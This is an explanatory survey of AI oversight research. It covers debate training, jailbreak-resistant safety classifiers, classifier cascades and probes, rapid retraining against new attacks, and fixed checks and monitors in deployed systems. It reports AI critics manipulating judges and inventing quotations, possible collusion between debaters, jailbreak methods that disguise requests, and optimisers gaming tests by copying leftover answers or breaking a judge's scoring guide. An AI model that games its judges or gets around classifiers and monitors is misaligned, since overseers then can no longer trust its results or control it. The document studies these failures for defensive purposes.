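A critic rewarded for winning may learn to persuade the judge by any means. In the first DeepMind runs, which had no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Even with a word limit, critics used bold type and capitals and complained about trivial ambiguities. One set of prompts told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode that instruction. Against the weakened judge, critics invented quotations.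 Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton reply that the critic's honesty matters little, because developers keep only the solver's first response after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whatever the facts. The results partly support them. When the prompt told critics to mislead the weakened judge, its verdicts got worse, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same. This may be because false attacks lowered the scores of correct and incorrect solutions alike, which left their order mostly intact. The collapse without a word limit shows that this defence does not always hold, and the word limit may itself stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

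The evidence from people is somewhat better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The improvement is real, but the final accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

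Results for AI judges were mixed. When given no prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. When copies of one model deliberated as a panel, members in a minority with the correct answer abandoned it more often than members with a wrong answer switched to the correct one. In panels that mixed different models, the pattern reversed.

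The obfuscated-arguments problem arises even if the honest debater is skilled and never exaggerates. A dishonest debater can support a false conclusion with an argument so long that nobody can find the faulty step. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false, but if it has to challenge one step and can't tell which is wrong, it will pick a sound one 999 times in 1,000, and the judge will see the challenge fail.

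Theorists have responded with new rules for the debate. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computation and a dishonest side gains nothing from having exponentially more. Their 2025 prover–estimator debate deals with obfuscation more directly, by having the second player estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, so it doesn't have to locate the error. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, built the first complete version of this protocol with trained language models. They designed the rewards to match the theory, yet present the experiment as a study of misaligned incentives.

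All these protocols need both models to try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They propose starting debate training while the models are still unlikely to collude. One test gave this approach some support. When the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. But the test was mild, because a prompt is much easier to override than a learned goal.

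Debate training has also not yet been shown to work outside mathematics, where a critic can point to a wrong calculation. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones when a task has no verifiable answer. For such tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress with a stronger judge that is not used in training. A stronger judge can fail too, as the gold judge did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

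## Updated classifiers and fixed rules in deployed systems

Once developers release a model, they no longer train it against the overseer's score. The optimiser is now a user who rewords a refused request, or an agent that tries another action when a monitor blocks the first. Developers also lose the gold standard that most of the experiments so far relied on. If a safety classifier wrongly passes a request, they may not find out until a customer complains days later, if they find out at all.

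### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic has published two generations of the classifiers that guard its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked content includes advice on acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed content includes explanations of school chemistry. The allowed categories keep the classifier from refusing every question on the subject.

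The rules become a classifier in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless replies.
2. Models translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples to make them more varied.
3. Another model reads descriptions of known attacks and invents new ones.
4. Developers add a pool of harmless text and fine-tune two language models on the result, one to check requests and one to check replies.

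To cover a new threat, developers edit the constitution, generate new data and retrain the classifier. They write a rule instead of thousands of labels, but the accuracy of the labels then depends on how well the generating model applies the rule.

Users see a reply as the model writes it, so the output classifier has to score it after every token. The classifier learns to predict from the text so far whether the full reply will be harmful. Early in training, its score at position t is the probability p_t that it computes there. As training continues, the score gradually shifts to the highest probability so far, max(p_1, …, p_t). This matches how the classifier is used, because the software stops the reply as soon as any score crosses the threshold.

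Sharma and colleagues offered outsiders up to $15,000 to break a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. No report contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The best reports mostly exploited the LLM grader that decided the payouts, for example with very long answers that covered more of its checklist.

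The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. A later version for chemical weapons blocked over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an additional 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. However, the attacks in that test came from an automated collection, and nobody had designed them in response to the new version.

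### Cascades and probes

Further testing exposed attacks that worked because each classifier checked only part of the exchange. Some scattered a request through harmless-looking text, and others disguised the reply so that it made sense only alongside the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an exchange classifier, which assesses the reply together with the request.

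Attackers who use such disguises get less accurate answers from the model. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced, so Cunningham and colleagues switched to a cascade. A small model screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a model that uses three times as much compute. The small model can raise many false alarms because each one leads only to a second check.

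The final version replaces the small model with a linear probe on the guarded model's own activations. The guarded model has already computed these, so the probe adds almost nothing. In one example, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model of 4 billion parameters. The probe sends 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the verdict on those exchanges combines the two scores:

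final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining a probe with a separate classifier works well because their scores on attacks are less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. In deployment the guarded model's weights are fixed, so its representations cannot drift away from what the probe learned to detect, as they could if the probe were used as a training penalty.

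In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious weaknesses | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
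| Probe with second-stage classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system thus costs 3.5% as much to run as the earlier classifiers (not 3.5% of the cost of running the guarded model). This saving is well measured, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The test questions and rewards also changed between systems. Experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade.

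### One harmful exchange in 100,000

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier detects 95% of the harmful ones, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless exchanges it flags, is 0.1%. Each day it then raises

true alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

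Only 95 of about 10,100 alarms, or 0.94%, are real. Halving the false-alarm rate raises that share to 1.9%. For half of the alarms to be real, the classifier could flag only about one in 105,000 harmless exchanges.

This classifier wrongly blocks one harmless exchange in a thousand, which may be acceptable for a filter. But it is a very poor source of labels for its own retraining, because a developer who treated every alarm as a harmful example would mislabel 99% of them. Checking every alarm by hand, at two minutes each, would take 336 hours a day, which is full-time work for 42 people.

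A cascade reduces this work. If a second stage keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, people have about 90 true and 100 false alarms left to read. This assumes that the second stage's errors are independent of the first's, which is rarely true of two models.

The missed exchanges are the most useful ones for retraining the classifier, but they are much harder to find. About 10 million exchanges a day raise no alarm and five of these are misses, so a random sample of 10,000 has only a 0.5% chance of containing one. The daily number of alarms would not reveal a new attack either. If an attack cut the true alarms from 95 to 50, the total would drop from 10,095 to 10,050, but it already varies by about 100 from day to day by chance. Developers therefore depend on customers' reports, paid attackers and published research to learn what their classifier misses.

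### Updating from a few cases

Attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated many published defences, including all eight in one study and twelve in another described in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) accept that some attacks will succeed and ask how quickly a guard can recover.

Researchers took one successful example of each of six attack strategies and had a language model write up to 1,000 variations on each example. They retrained the guard on these variations together with harmless requests, and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. Averaged over three guarded models, the success rate of new attacks fell by 99.6% when they used the same strategies and by 93.6% when they used altered versions. When the guard was retrained without the variations, 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with them.

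Peng and colleagues also had a language model turn the same examples into fixed text-matching patterns. With one example of each strategy, these patterns cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on altered versions than the retrained guard did. This is direct evidence that a learned overseer handles variation better than a list of patterns.

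The test was still easier than real use. The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, so no attacker studied the updated guard to find a way around it. They also assumed that the developer can recognise a successful attack afterwards. They point out that rapid response is a poor fit for threats where one harmful answer can do great damage.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes updates to a working product, the Chinese company Sangfor's guard model with 1.7 billion parameters. After staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples of it, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. The system keeps all the examples that the current guard gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and only some of the rest.

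The harmless half is needed because a guard facing a new threat can flag harmless requests as well as miss harmful ones. On role-play requests, the original guard caught 97% of the harmful ones but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. On gambling, it caught only 43% of the harmful requests. After the updates, it caught at least 97% of the harmful requests of both kinds and flagged less than 2% of the harmless ones.

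Each new version of the classifier is trained from the same base model on the examples kept from every round. It is deployed if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. F1, given here on a scale of 0 to 100, is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of harmful texts caught.

| Threat, in order of update | Original guard | Just before its update | Just after | After all six updates |
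|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archaic language | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical safety | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Symbolic notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Every update fixed the threat it targeted, and the earlier gains lasted, as they should when each version trains on data from all rounds. The updates helped much less with threats that had not yet been targeted. After five rounds, the score on symbolic notation had risen only from 58.0 to 68.7. These results suggest that updating a classifier against known attacks only slightly improves its defence against new kinds.

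From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language for which the models wrote poor training examples. Some of the paper's authors work for Sangfor, and the main test sets come from the company's own traffic. The results do not show how long each fix lasted against people trying to evade it.

A round of automated retraining takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the company's manual process, measured from when staff confirm the threat. In the example with 10 million exchanges, the classifier misses five harmful ones a day. Collecting 30 examples would take six days even if all the misses were of the same kind and all were noticed. The full response would then take 160 to 168 hours with automated retraining and 184 to 234 without it, so most of the delay comes from finding the examples.

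Software can help discover inputs that a classifier was not trained on. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that detects prompts unlike its training data and learns from them. When Ming and colleagues tested it, it never flagged the two kinds of misinformation, because they looked like ordinary text. Their own system compares the meaning of each conversation with its nearest training examples, groups the unusual conversations and sends any group of at least 30 to staff. They keep a person at this step because attackers could otherwise feed the system false examples.

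Developers can also update a guard model without retraining it, by adding new attacks to a memory that it consults. In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a guard with 3 billion parameters that looks up the two most similar past attacks before it assesses a prompt. They report that it stopped 99.6% of attacks. But the same judge model supplied the reward during training and graded the final results, so part of that score may reflect how well the guard learned to satisfy its judge.

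### The case for fixed checks

All these guards can be wrong about an input that nobody has tried yet. A fixed check can offer a firmer guarantee within its scope. For example, an agent without access to a file cannot read it, however it words its request.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that the results of such checks should be final. The argument draws on several months of running systems in which one language model rewrites another's instructions and an LLM judge scores the results, mostly in contract and compliance work. In one case, agents found the expected answers in files left over from earlier tests and passed all 47 cases in a set. Without access to files, they passed 68.1%. A more capable judge would not have solved this, because the copied answers matched the expected ones.

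In another case, the optimiser learned to fill explanations with words the judge scored highly. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects.

Wahi also tried to improve a judge of software quality by rewriting its instructions, but four rounds of rewriting did not help. Making the judge give its reasons before its score then raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. The evidence for this change is weaker than that increase suggests, because the original instructions had already reached 46.3%. The gain over them is three of 54 code repositories, and a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

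Wahi's solution puts the checks in an order of authority. A program first tests each proposed change, for instance by limiting the number of edits and confirming that the output format still works. An LLM judge then reviews the change and can reject it, but cannot rescue one that the program has rejected. Finally, the system reruns the tests and undoes the change if the pass rate has fallen. Writing M and T for the program's and the judge's approval (1 or 0) and R for the pass rate, the rule is

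apply the change only if M = 1 and T = 1

keep it only if R(after) ≥ R(before)

In the last step, the system reversed six changes that the judge had approved but that made the results worse. One had cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi also plants test cases that no honest answer can pass, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This can expose cheating by unforeseen methods.

The case for fixed rules is strongest for permission limits, because they restrict what a system can do. An agent that can draft payments but not send them cannot send a wrong payment. Nobody has to sort true alarms from false ones, and the limit needs no new labels when the agent finds a new strategy. The variety argument does not apply either, since one block can stop any number of different actions. The drawback is that the agent also cannot send correct payments.

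### Where fixed checks fail

A fixed check covers only what its author foresaw. Wahi's scan for forbidden instructions recognises known phrasings, so the same instruction worded differently would pass. Permission limits also do little when the harm comes from text the system must be free to write. For example, a chatbot that helps chemistry students has to discuss chemistry, so something must judge which answers are dangerous.

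An optimiser can exploit errors in fixed checks, just as it exploits a judge's errors. In an early version of Wahi's system, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output no longer contained scores, so the program that read it filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. The human scores were close enough to 3 that the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the broken instructions as the best version. Another program recorded clauses as compliant whenever their metadata lacked a certain phrase, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. The optimiser then deleted correct tax rules to match the faulty labels.

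Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals by the fixed checks in about 50 rounds, but not all are clear successes. The total includes the placeholder incident, which Wahi says only a human audit caught. Two more occurred because the optimiser's instructions allowed more examples than the program did. The rerun tests are also not fully mechanical, because an LLM judge decides whether free-form contract work passes.

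The software around a good classifier can fail. During Sharma and colleagues' bounty programme, a coding error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply, so one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

### How a layered system divides the work

These weaknesses suggest a division of labour. Permissions block actions the system never needs, and programs check anything with a definite right answer. Learned classifiers judge the remaining text and actions in two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens everything, and one that uses more checks what the first flags. People review the few cases left, and the failures they confirm become training data.

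A fixed rule can block a forbidden action, but a series of permitted actions can add up to something the user ruled out. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused access. To catch such sequences, OpenAI added a monitor that checks the whole course of a task for signs that the model is getting around a restriction, and that can pause the session and alert the user. The company also turned the observed failures into new tests, and reports that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in use.

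How quickly a layer acts determines which harms it can prevent. AINews reports that another OpenAI monitor, which reviews the company's internal agents, rates each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends and alerts a human team to possible problems. These ratings can supply labels for an update, but they arrive too late to stop an action that takes seconds, so permissions and blocking filters have to cover such actions. OpenAI plans to have the monitor block actions in real time. Monitoring on this scale requires substantial computing power, and TheZvi quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems.

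Developers can also link the layers so that what the monitors find changes what an agent may do. Telukunta and colleagues propose doing this with an error budget. For example, an agent allowed 100 bad decisions in 10,000 gains freedom while it stays well below that number and loses it as the budget runs out. However, the budget depends on detecting the errors. A monitor that misses half of them would count only 50 when the agent had already made 100, and the agent would keep its freedom.

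A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Sharma and colleagues offer a simple calculation of the kind a safety case might contain, though they do not present a full one. They assume that a dangerous project has many steps and that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at every step of a ten-step project is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative, and it depends heavily on independence. A universal jailbreak would remove most of the protection, because one strategy would work at nearly every step.
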